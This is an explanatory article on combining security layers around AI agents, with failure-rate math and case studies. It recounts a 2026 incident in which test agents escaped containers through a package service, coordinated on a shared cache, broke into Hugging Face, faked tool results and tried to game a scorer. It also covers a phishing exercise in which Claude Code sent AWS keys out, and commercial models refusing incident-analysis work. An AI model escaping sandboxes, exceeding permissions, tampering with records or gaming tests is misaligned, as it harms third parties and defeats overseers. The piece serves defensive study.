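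Permissions can't prevent every misuse. The support agent is allowed to read any customer's record, so only the number it reads in one job distinguishes a normal job from a theft. Monitoring shows the company how many records the agent reads in a normal job, and the company can then have the database or a broker refuse to go beyond that number.

Monitoring is most accurate for agents with narrow routines, like the support agent, because their normal behavior is easy to learn. Hard limits are also easiest to write for these agents. A general coding assistant has to depend more on the monitor, whose error rates are like auto mode's. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

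## How the layers combine and what makes them fail together

The support company can install all four controls and still have only one that affects a particular attack. In the table below, the attacker has taken over the agent through a malicious ticket, and the company has set up the controls described so far.

| Harm and route | Egress limits | Narrow credentials | Private ingress | Runtime monitoring |
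|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft: send customer records to an outside server | Block it | Limit the loss to names, plans and purchases | No effect | Raises an alarm when the network refuses the connection |
| Theft: copy the records into a report for an accomplice | No effect | Limit the loss to names, plans and purchases | No effect | May notice how many records the agent reads |
| Destruction: delete the customer table | No effect | Block it | No effect | Raises an alarm when the database refuses |
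| Destruction: write false figures in new reports | No effect | No effect | No effect | May notice figures that don't match the database |
| Attacks on others: break into a stranger's website | Block it | No effect | No effect | Raises an alarm when the network refuses the connection |

Only monitoring can catch the false reports. Database permissions and an alarm are both meant to protect against the attempt to delete the customer table, but the alarm goes off only if the database rejects the command. If someone has given the agent's role permission to delete, the database allows the command and the alarm doesn't go off.

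Private ingress has no effect in any row because the attack arrived as a ticket. It helps at an earlier stage, by blocking strangers who would need to connect to the agent to take it over.

Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a control on one part of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another part. Chu sorted 116 papers by seven parts of an agent, such as its memory and its tools, and by four time scales on which attacks unfold. Seven of the 28 combinations had no published defense, although three of those seven had documented attacks. Chu sorted the papers alone and left out most vendor reports, so the count of seven is uncertain.

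### Multiplying the failure rates

Suppose an attack does have to get past all four layers, and each layer fails against 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, meaning that one layer's failure makes the others no more likely to fail, the rates multiply:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

One attack in 10,000 would then succeed.

Reliability engineers correct this figure for common-cause failures, in which one event disables several components. The simplest correction is the beta-factor model, which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) describes. It assumes that a fixed share β of each component's failures comes from events that disable the whole group. If m layers each fail at a total rate Q, they all fail together at a rate of about

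P = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)^m

The term βQ covers the shared events, and the rest covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If each of four layers fails 10% of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared, P is 0.01 + 0.00007, so about one attack in 100 gets past all four. That is a hundred times the rate if the layers failed independently.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two layers | Four layers | Six layers |
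|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 93 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 55 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 100 |

When 10% of failures are shared across layers, going from four layers to six barely reduces the chance that every layer fails. Cutting shared failures to 1% makes that chance about nine times smaller with only four layers.

Nobody has measured β for an agent's security controls, so the 10% is only an illustration. For industrial safety equipment, Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* describes an international standard that estimates β from a checklist of about 40 questions and gives 1% to 10% for sensors. The model is also crude because it assumes a shared event disables every component. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, this makes it slightly pessimistic for groups of three or four components and more so for larger groups. Engineers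 mostly apply it to similar parts, such as identical pumps, but a firewall and a database role have much less in common.

### An attacker who can try again

These calculations treat each attack as a random event, but attackers choose what to try. A firewall with a faulty rule lets the same forbidden connection through every time. The 10% describes the company's uncertainty about whether the fault exists, not the share of attempts that get through.

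*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) defends the use of probability in security because a company doesn't know which attack will come next or which flaws its own system has. But it also points out that intruders who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. A failure rate estimated before the discovery is little help in predicting what happens afterwards.

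Retries also improve an attacker's odds. If one attempt in 10,000 gets past all four layers, an attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who can defeat one layer at a time, and keep that progress, needs only about 40 attempts on average if each attempt has a 10% chance of defeating the current layer.

Monitoring is valuable even if it misses most attempts. About 36 of those 40 attempts fail. If the monitor has only a 10% chance of detecting each failure, there is about a 2% chance that all 36 go unnoticed. An alarm helps only if a person or an automatic rule then shuts down the agent.

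The attacker can also take whichever route is easiest. Suppose the company improves its egress limits to stop 99% of forbidden connections instead of 90%. An attacker who copies customer records into a report makes no forbidden connection, so the improvement does nothing to stop that theft. The company would do better to limit how many customer records the agent can read in one job.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

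Having different people build each layer may not be enough to make their failures independent. Computer scientists tested a similar use of separate builders in the 1980s, called N-version programming. Several programmers write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's answer. This works best if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

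Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested 27 programs that students at two universities had written without discussing the work. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more tests and compared its 241 outputs per test with those of a trusted reference program.

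Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 127 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Each shared mistake that Knight and Leveson analyzed appeared in programs from both universities. In one case, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately make the same mistakes there.

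The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students objected that the experiment's student programmers had used a casual development process on a small problem. The critics also said their own experiments had produced different results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that those experiments had never tested for statistical independence. Knight and Leveson had the stronger case, because a NASA-led group ran that test on 20 programs developed much as the critics recommended and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

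Correlated failures reduced the benefit of voting in the original experiment but did not remove it. The average failure rate still fell from 0.0007 for one version to 0.00004 for a group of three.

Programs written by AI coding agents also tend to fail on the same tests. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by agents from several vendors in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with 115 expected under independence. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had blamed the programmers' misunderstandings.

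Using different models to write code makes shared failures somewhat less likely. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among programs from different models achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs. A company that has one model write its firewall rules, permissions and alerts may therefore get the same mistake in all three.

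The support agent's layers do different jobs, so the numbers from these experiments don't apply to them directly, but the layers can fail together for the same reason. An engineer who doesn't realize that strangers can open accounts on a storage service may leave the same gap in both the proxy's rules and the monitor's.

Testing can reveal some failures that the layers share, but when failures are very rare, it can't prove that the layers fail independently. Butler and Finelli make this argument about software that lives depend on in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. The support company doesn't need that level of reliability, but to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 attacks gets through, it would still have to run about 30,000 realistic attacks and see none succeed.

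### Choosing layers with different weaknesses

Layers can also do better than independence. Littlewood and Strigini show this for two intrusion detectors, A and B. If θ_A(x) is the chance that A misses attack x, and Q_A is A's average miss rate over all attacks, then

P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, cov, is positive when both detectors tend to miss the same attacks and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses. The formula assumes that, for any given attack, the two detectors' misses are independent.

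Suppose half the attacks on the support agent use a forbidden destination and half misuse a permitted service. An alarm at the proxy misses 10% of the first kind and 90% of the second. An alarm on database queries misses 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. Each alarm misses half of all attacks on average, so the company might expect any pair of alarms to miss 25%.

| Pair of alarms | Missed by both, on average | Missed by both if the attacker picks the easier route |
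|---|---|---|
| Proxy alarm and another with the same weaknesses | 41% | 81% |
| Proxy alarm and database alarm | 9% | 9% |

The averages for single alarms don't show this difference. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the two best detectors don't necessarily make the best pair. A pair whose alarms cover each other's weaknesses has a larger advantage against an attacker who adapts, because neither route is easy.

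This approach is called tailored diversity. Simply separating two components, for example by running them on different machines, can at best make their failures independent. Nobody can know a detector's miss rate for every possible attack, so the company has to test each monitor against broad types of attack and compare the results for each type, not just a single overall score.

### What the layers share

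Rausand distinguishes the root cause of a failure, which explains why one component failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several did. He advises looking for coupling factors by looking for similarities, such as the same software, staff, procedures or location. For the support agent, the main ones are these:

| What the layers share | How one event can disable several | How to separate them |
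|---|---|---|
| Control plane | An attacker who can change settings opens the firewall, widens the agent's permissions and turns off logging | Keep network rules, permissions and logs in accounts with different administrators |
| Administrator account | An attacker phishes one person who can change every layer | Give each administrator fewer powers, and require a second person for major changes |
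| Proxy | One flaw affects the filter, the keys it adds and the log it writes | Keep keys in a separate broker, and collect logs from the database and storage service too |
| Kernel | Code that escapes a container can tamper with every control on the same machine | Run the agent in a virtual machine, with the controls on other machines |
| Vendor | One faulty update or stolen signing key affects several products | Use another supplier for a control that has to survive the vendor's failure |
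| Response team | One overloaded person misses alarms from every monitor | Shut the agent down automatically after the clearest alarms |
| False assumption | Every rule relies on the same mistaken belief | Ask people who didn't design the rules to test what they assume |

The control plane needs particular care because someone who controls it doesn't have to defeat the layers. In July 2026, agents with stolen credentials created public load balancers that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure.

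Extra copies of a component help only if the attacker has to defeat each one separately. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which direct computers looking up web addresses. If each server has its own strong password, an attacker who guesses passwords has 13 times as much work. But if all of them run software with the same back door, the extra servers add almost no work. If corrupting one server can corrupt the rest, extra servers give the attacker more places to start.

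Maintenance can also spread a mistake across several layers. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes three pumps that workers service a month apart, testing each one before servicing the next. The test will probably reveal an error on one pump before anyone repeats it on all three. The support company could similarly change its firewall rules and database permissions on different days and test the agent in between.

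A false assumption is the hardest shared cause to find, because every component works as designed. Suppose the company believes that only its own staff can read the reports folder, but a contractor also has access. The proxy allows the agent to upload reports, the storage service accepts the agent's key, and the monitor classifies the uploads as normal. If an attacker gets the agent to copy customer records into a report, the contractor can read them without triggering an alert. The approved-domain attack on Claude Cowork succeeded in a similar way, because Anthropic had treated its own API as a safe destination.

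### Cowork's inner and outer mechanisms

An attacker who took over the kernel of Claude Cowork's virtual machine could disable four of the machine's six isolation mechanisms at once, so the six aren't independent layers. Anthropic says it kept those four minimal because the two outside the kernel provide the rest of the protection.

It therefore makes sense to group controls by what they depend on before counting them. All six mechanisms can contribute against an attacker who doesn't control the kernel. If the attacker does control it, Cowork has only two, and both presumably rely on the same host computer.

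Anthropic also had to deal with a common-cause failure that involved no attacker. In the original design, the agent's loop ran inside the virtual machine with the code the agent wrote. Unlike in Claude Code, no program outside the virtual machine could exempt a command from the restrictions.

When Cowork's virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, including the agent that could have helped the user find the problem. Anthropic moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and onto the host computer, but kept code execution inside. Anthropic says this had little effect on security because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks the agent's code can use. However, the virtual machine no longer confines the loop, which still processes text from strangers. A flaw in the loop's software would presumably do more damage on the host than inside the virtual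 machine.

### How one layer can help or weaken another

A credential that works only from the company's network makes the egress limits more useful. An attacker who finds the support agent's storage key in a log can use it only from inside the network, where the proxy can check and record the requests.

Private ingress can make monitoring more accurate. Only the scheduler can start a job, and it supplies the ticket number, so a monitor outside the sandbox can identify the customer each job concerns and raise an alarm as soon as the agent looks up someone else. If anyone could start a job with any instructions, the monitor could not reliably determine which records the agent needed.

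The proxy's refusals also help the monitor detect attacks, but mainly when the egress policy is strict. A proxy that allows connections to most of the internet refuses few requests, so its log contains few clear signs of an attack.

Combining functions can also weaken the system. Suppose the company has the proxy add the keys for the model provider, the ticket system, the package store and cloud storage. This keeps all four keys away from the agent. But the proxy has to process every request the agent sends, including any that an attacker has designed to exploit a flaw in the proxy. If one of these succeeds, the attacker gets the four keys, a way out of the network and control of a log that the monitor depends on.

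Narrow scopes would still limit what the attacker could do with those keys. The company can reduce the damage further by running the broker on a separate machine and giving it its own rules about which requests get a key. But if the broker adds a key to anything the proxy forwards, an attacker who controls the proxy can still use every key without copying it.

Monitoring can create its own weaknesses. A tool that sends error reports to an outside company needs an outbound connection, which adds another permitted destination. It may also copy customer records into the reports. Similarly, Knight and Leveson noted that adding redundant hardware parts can make a system less reliable because more parts can fail.

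### The February 2026 phishing exercise

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude Code sent an employee's AWS keys to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. One false assumption caused several checks to fail together. The researcher's email looked like an ordinary request from a colleague to run something, and it included a prompt ready to paste.

Private ingress would not have helped. The employee started Claude Code and pasted in the prompt, so the attacker never had to connect to the agent.

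The checks that judge intent would probably have failed too. An employee who had just pasted the prompt would have had little reason to refuse the steps it led to. Claude treated the instructions as its user's own. Anthropic says there was nothing unusual for a classifier to catch, and that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. Human approval, the model's judgment and the classifier all relied on the user to know what the instructions would do, so they were not independent layers.

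Egress limits would have blocked the upload no matter who asked for it, as long as they covered the command Claude used and the outside address wasn't on the allowlist. An attacker who knew the allowlist could have rewritten the prompt to send the keys through a permitted service.

Limits on file access would have stopped the attack one step earlier by keeping Claude from reading the keys. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox by default allows reads and denies network access, so someone would have had to block the key file explicitly.

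Narrow credentials would have limited what a thief could do with the keys, though they would not have stopped Claude from sending them. Keys that worked only from the company's network would have been useless on the attacker's own computer. Temporary keys would soon have expired. A permanent administrator key, by contrast, could have given the attacker control of the whole cloud account.

A network monitor might have flagged the upload, though probably after the keys had gone. Even a late alert would have been useful, because the theft causes little harm if the company cancels the keys before the attacker uses them.

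The network block and the file block can each stop this attack alone. But in Claude Code, both can depend on the same optional sandbox, so an employee who never turns it on has neither.

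## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, layer by layer

In mid-2026, several of OpenAI's controls likewise depended on a single service that supplied software packages. Agents taking a security test used that service to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face. Both companies have published accounts of the incident, and outside researchers have studied many of the agents' own records.

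### The test

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a specified flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full capabilities, so it ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It also left out the system prompts and the reviewing model that it uses in its products.

Each agent worked in its own container with no direct internet access. Agents installed software through Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory could fetch packages from the internet for the containers.

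Some of the tasks were probably impossible, since no model has ever solved 198 of them. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget kept looking for another way to pass.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. These shares come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety group.

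### From a missing file to administrator rights

On May 8, during a training run, an agent got a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. It couldn't reach them, so it used server-side request forgery to try to make the package service fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file on the service. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file and left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the service, partly by using what they learned from the notes.

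On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the service by exploiting a flaw in how it renewed tokens. They created accounts for themselves and, within three days, could run commands on the service. On July 4, their traffic overloaded it. Responders found the unauthorized accounts the next day and took the service offline. OpenAI switched to a rebuilt copy on July 6 and resumed the tests on July 7.

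Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8, about three hours after the earliest run that Wijk and colleagues studied began. Later that day, they set up a new message board by writing messages as folder names in the service's cache. Over the next five days, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

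### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early the next morning, the same agent used a malicious dataset to make a Hugging Face worker, a machine that processes uploaded data, return its settings. These included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. Eleven and a half hours later, another agent ran a command on a worker.

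Agents eventually ran code on 41 workers. According to OpenAI, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of machines) in under 13 hours. They also used the stolen private-network key to get past the network protection around four private code repositories and downloaded them.

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts, which peaked at 7,677 on July 11. The July 9 count covers the agents' escape and preparations, so the total exceeds the number of actions aimed at Hugging Face.

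OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the main aim of the attack was probably to learn how ExploitGym scored its tasks. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct answers. But they had read the test's published description and expected a scorer to check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's setup had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

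### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company noticed the attack with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. The system flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals, none of which exposed it alone.

Hugging Face cut off access on July 13, two days after the first worker disclosed its settings. The attack had already slowed by then, because many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped at about 01:30 on July 12. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. The delay still mattered, because the remaining agents copied the private code early on July 13. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face later made sure that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

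Hugging Face had AI agents analyze more than 17,000 recorded events to understand what the attacker had done. Commercial models refused the work because it involved real attack commands, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. When the company disclosed the break-in on July 16, it still didn't know whose models were behind the attack.

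OpenAI didn't know the source of the intrusion either when it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. On July 19, OpenAI traced an alert about unusual activity on its research network to the agents and found Hugging Face credentials among their files. It sent the credentials to Hugging Face the next day and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service during its investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

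### The network blocked the direct route

OpenAI's limits on direct connections worked even after a sandbox failed. On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its container and tried to reach the internet from there, but the network blocked the connection. The agent then reached the internet by exploiting the package service, which had wider access than the agent. Files had left Claude Cowork through an approved service in much the same way.

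OpenAI tried to close this route after the July 5 investigation by restricting the kinds of requests agents could send to the service. Soon after the rebuild, three attempts to reach outside addresses failed. Less than two days later, agents got through using a flaw that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about. They could do this because OpenAI had blocked the known methods but left the connection itself in place.

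The support agent's package store could carry the same risk. If it fetches packages from the internet whenever the agent requests them, the agent might be able to reach the internet through it, even though the agent's own firewall blocks direct connections.

### The shared credential

OpenAI gave many of its workloads (separate training or test runs) the same fairly narrow credential, meant for reading packages from the package service. In June, agents used it to obtain a genuine renewal token, then sent that token to the service with a forged administrator token. The service should have rejected the forged token because its signature was invalid, but it returned a valid administrator token.

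A narrow scope protects against a compromised agent only if the service that enforces the scope works correctly. Separate credentials wouldn't have fixed this flaw, because an agent could presumably have exploited it with its own credential. But Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, points out that the package service treated all workloads with the same credential as one user. Separate credentials would have made it easier to identify the workload responsible and cut off only that one.

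OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6, but this didn't isolate the agents from each other. The rebuilt service still accepted some requests without a login, and the permissions needed to install packages also let agents create the folders they used for messages.

On July 13, agents exploited another flaw, in how the service processed one type of package, and stole the key that signed its tokens. They could then produce administrator tokens whenever they wanted. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found the signing key in a part of the cache that anyone on the network could read, along with code for forging tokens. They used the key and code to become administrators again, then took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

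This material was probably left behind because nobody noticed the second compromise for six days, so nobody cleaned up after it. Horatau blames OpenAI's first cleanup, but the rebuilt service started with an empty cache on July 6, a week before the key was stolen.

### Open doors at other organizations

The agents' main base outside OpenAI was the Modal customer's application that required no login. They controlled its container by the evening of July 9 and later joined Hugging Face's private network from there. Modal's own platform wasn't compromised.

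The agents could already reach the internet, but the package service could send only certain kinds of request, and Hugging Face blocked some requests from OpenAI's servers. The outside application let them run scripts and send any request. Requiring a login might have kept them out of that application, though they could have looked for another. The application's owner had nothing to do with ExploitGym, so poor control of inbound access at one organization helped an attacker reach another.

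Private ingress couldn't have kept the malicious dataset out, because Hugging Face's business is to accept files from strangers, and the stolen user credentials made the uploads look like those of ordinary customers. Hugging Face had to protect itself by processing those files safely and limiting what each worker could reach. The limits on workers held in some places. For example, one agent with a worker's temporary credentials couldn't use them to read the cluster's stored secrets.

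### The June 27 alert

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face, and one more afterwards.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did | What agents did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing that OpenAI reports | Became administrators of the package service a month later |
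| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected port scanning | Investigated and let the test continue | Ran their own commands on the service from June 29 |
| July 5 | An outage led responders to the unauthorized accounts | Rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7 | Reached the internet again on July 8 |
| July 19 | The monitoring tool detected unusual requests involving identities | Began stopping the runs five and a half hours later | Read 956 stored secrets before the runs stopped |

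The June 27 alert is the most revealing because the monitor worked and the responders understood much of what they saw. They traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and recognized that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run, although agents had gained administrator rights the evening before.

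OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. One plausible reason is that port scanning looks normal in a hacking test. Staff wouldn't have had to make that judgment if there had been a clear rule that any attempt to leave the test environment ends the run.

When a second group of responders investigated the outage in early July, the leaders responsible for detection and response still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI. They treated the problem as a compromised service and repaired the service, but the agents still tended to look for a way out and share it.

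After the July 19 alert, staff had the right information, but the agents moved faster than they did. The secrets the agents read included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't say that the agents used these credentials, but an attacker who could disable those sensors might have prevented further alerts.

### One service with four roles

The package service connected most of these failures.

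| Role | How agents used it | What this weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Supply route | Replaced a trusted container image in its cache with their own | OpenAI's control over which code its tests run |
| Network exit | Made it send requests to the internet | The limits on outbound connections |
| Credential store | Stole its signing key and shared other organizations' credentials through it | The limits on what each credential could do |
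| Message channel | Left notes, tools and instructions for other agents | The separation between containers |

OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the replaced image, so the first role did no known damage. The other three supported each other. Messages spread a method for reaching the internet, internet access led to Hugging Face's credentials, and the message board passed those credentials to agents in other containers.

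The service linked these failures. OpenAI had four apparent layers of defense in its containers, network rules, credentials and monitoring tool. The first three relied on the service, which every agent could reach and which soon proved to have several unknown flaws. Willison notes that JFrog's release notes for the repaired version list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

Making the service read-only might not have closed the message channel. On another board, agents requested pages with invented names, and the service stored each name in its cache, where other agents could read it. Agents can pass messages this way through any shared cache that adds entries on request.

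On July 20, OpenAI removed the service from its research containers before starting a wider redesign. Removing it eliminated both the exit and the main message board.

### Would OpenAI's current safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, because agents had been on the internet for three days by the time the first Hugging Face worker exposed its settings, so the system would have had plenty of time to detect something.

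The agents' reasoning was also unusually easy to interpret. Wijk and colleagues found that agents wrote openly about cheating and recognized that the attack was outside their task. At least 20% clearly expressed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, but they didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning. Detecting the attack by monitoring reasoning would have been much easier at OpenAI than in the AI Security Institute's incident, in which Mythos 5 described its real targets as simulated.

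A monitor that read only the agents' actions could have had more trouble. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. But Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they studied, in which an agent had made a tool appear to return a false result. All of these were small tests, and the preparations were visible in the transcripts. OpenAI's statement and these findings may refer to different records.

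OpenAI has no comparable evidence that an alert would have ended the attack. On June 27, it had an alert and a largely correct diagnosis, but the run continued. OpenAI has since written stricter rules for pausing runs, but the claim about the monitor is only that staff would have received a warning. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, and it improved its methods for finding this behavior after it knew what to look for. With tens of thousands of agents running at once, even a low false-alarm rate could produce so many false warnings that staff miss a real one.

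OpenAI's other comparisons involve the safeguards it had left out of the test. In preliminary experiments, agents given the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product tried to compromise infrastructure less than 1% as often as agents without them. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. These results are encouraging for customers, but they don't show how to run a test that must omit these safeguards.

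Outsiders can check some parts of the story better than others:

- Hugging Face has its own logs of the attack, and the security company HiddenLayer, in *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, drew on more than 500 files that the agents had left in public repositories.
- Wijk and colleagues read message-board records and about 1,300 transcripts, which support the account of how the agents worked together.
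- Nobody outside OpenAI has published a test of its claim about the monitor. The effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its response were outside the scope of the METR investigation.

The METR investigation has limits even within its scope. OpenAI supplied the data, set the dates and could remove non-public information. Because the transcripts were so long, the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyze them. They say they probably missed some of its errors. The account of the dismissed alert comes from OpenAI alone, but OpenAI had little reason to invent something so embarrassing.

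### A new kind of attacker or an ordinary isolation failure

OpenAI calls this the first known case of a collective of AI agents attacking without authorization. It argues that defenders can no longer assume that sophisticated attacks need constant human direction or are limited by what a few people can keep track of. Agents can share discoveries and combine weaknesses that look harmless one at a time. OpenAI also concludes that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, meaning the models pursued their goal in ways nobody wanted.

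Horatau, a security engineer, reads the same report as a familiar failure of isolation. OpenAI put models trained to find vulnerabilities in an environment that wasn't built for hostile code, and gave all of them access to one service with an internet connection. In this view, the environment partly explains what looks like a new ability of the models. The message board required no hacking, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared place to write. The security company Elastic also calls the path through Hugging Face familiar and says its existing detection rules cover such behavior, though it has a commercial interest in those rules.

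The evidence from inside OpenAI mostly supports Horatau's account of the cause. The agents needed a shared channel to form a collective of this size and a way out to attack Hugging Face, and removing one badly placed service would have taken away both. However, Horatau goes too far in saying that OpenAI hadn't planned for a sandbox to fail. OpenAI had planned for that failure, and the network blocked the agent that took over its virtual machine on July 9, but OpenAI overlooked what the package service could do.

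OpenAI's reading has better support on what the agents did once they could communicate. One agent found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into a worker, a second reproduced the method and shared it, and a third found a way to run commands. Hundreds of others then joined in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran.

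That conclusion is uncertain because nobody has run the comparison. The group of agents was large and persistent, but it also wasted much of its effort duplicating work, getting into conflicts and spending days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. By July 13, the agents still hadn't found the general method of cheating they were looking for.

Both sides recommend much the same defenses. OpenAI says least privilege, isolation and strong authentication remain as important as ever, and that separate controls should not depend on each other. The practical difference is that agents leave defenders less time to find and fix mistakes. OpenAI closed one route through the package service on July 6, and agents had another by July 8. A human attacker might have found it too, but probably not in the same few hours.

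The disagreement matters more for Hugging Face than for OpenAI. OpenAI controlled the environment and could have removed the shared service before the test began. Hugging Face could not control how OpenAI isolated its agents, and it had to keep accepting files from strangers while hundreds of those agents ran through the weekend.

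## What cloud breaches show about credential scope as the last barrier

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that once OpenAI's agents could run commands on a Hugging Face worker, they advanced mostly by using exposed service credentials they found along the way. It recommends least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine identities, which it might also have recommended against a human intruder.

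Many engineers make a stronger claim, that narrow credentials are the last barrier. If the application, the network and the monitoring all fail, the attacker still gets only what the stolen credential allows. In one sense this can't be false, because a credential's scope is simply what services will accept from it. But it protects a company only if four other things are true:

- The job needs little access in the first place.
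- Nothing that the credential opens contains another credential.
- Services check credentials correctly, and no attacker can issue new ones.
- The company cancels a stolen credential before the thief uses it.

Public breach reports include failures of all four.

### Capital One's firewall

The 2019 theft of credit card applications from the bank Capital One affected about 106 million people, according to Krebs on Security (2019). The bank stored the applications in Amazon's cloud, where it also ran a web application firewall, which inspects requests from the internet and blocks known attacks. A source close to the investigation told Krebs on Security that a configuration mistake let the intruder make the firewall relay requests to the cloud's metadata service, which returned temporary keys for the firewall's role.

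The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019) gives the next steps in its description of a file that the intruder left on GitHub. The first of the file's three commands fetched the keys, the second listed the names of more than 700 storage buckets, and the third copied the contents of every bucket that the role had permission to read.

The bank's logs show an attempt to reach its data on March 12 and copying on March 22. The bank still had not noticed the theft 117 days later, on July 17, when a stranger emailed its address for reporting security flaws with a link to the file on GitHub. A jury later convicted Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, of seven federal crimes, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*.

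Amazon and its critics disagreed about the cause. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*, Amazon blamed the firewall's configuration, made worse by permissions that were "likely broader than intended". Amazon had an interest in blaming its customer's settings, but the source who spoke to Krebs also said that the role had too many permissions, which let the firewall list and read the files in any bucket. The complaint confirms copying from only some of the buckets. Either way, the credential's scope was enforced as the bank had set it, and it still allowed the theft of tens of millions of applications.

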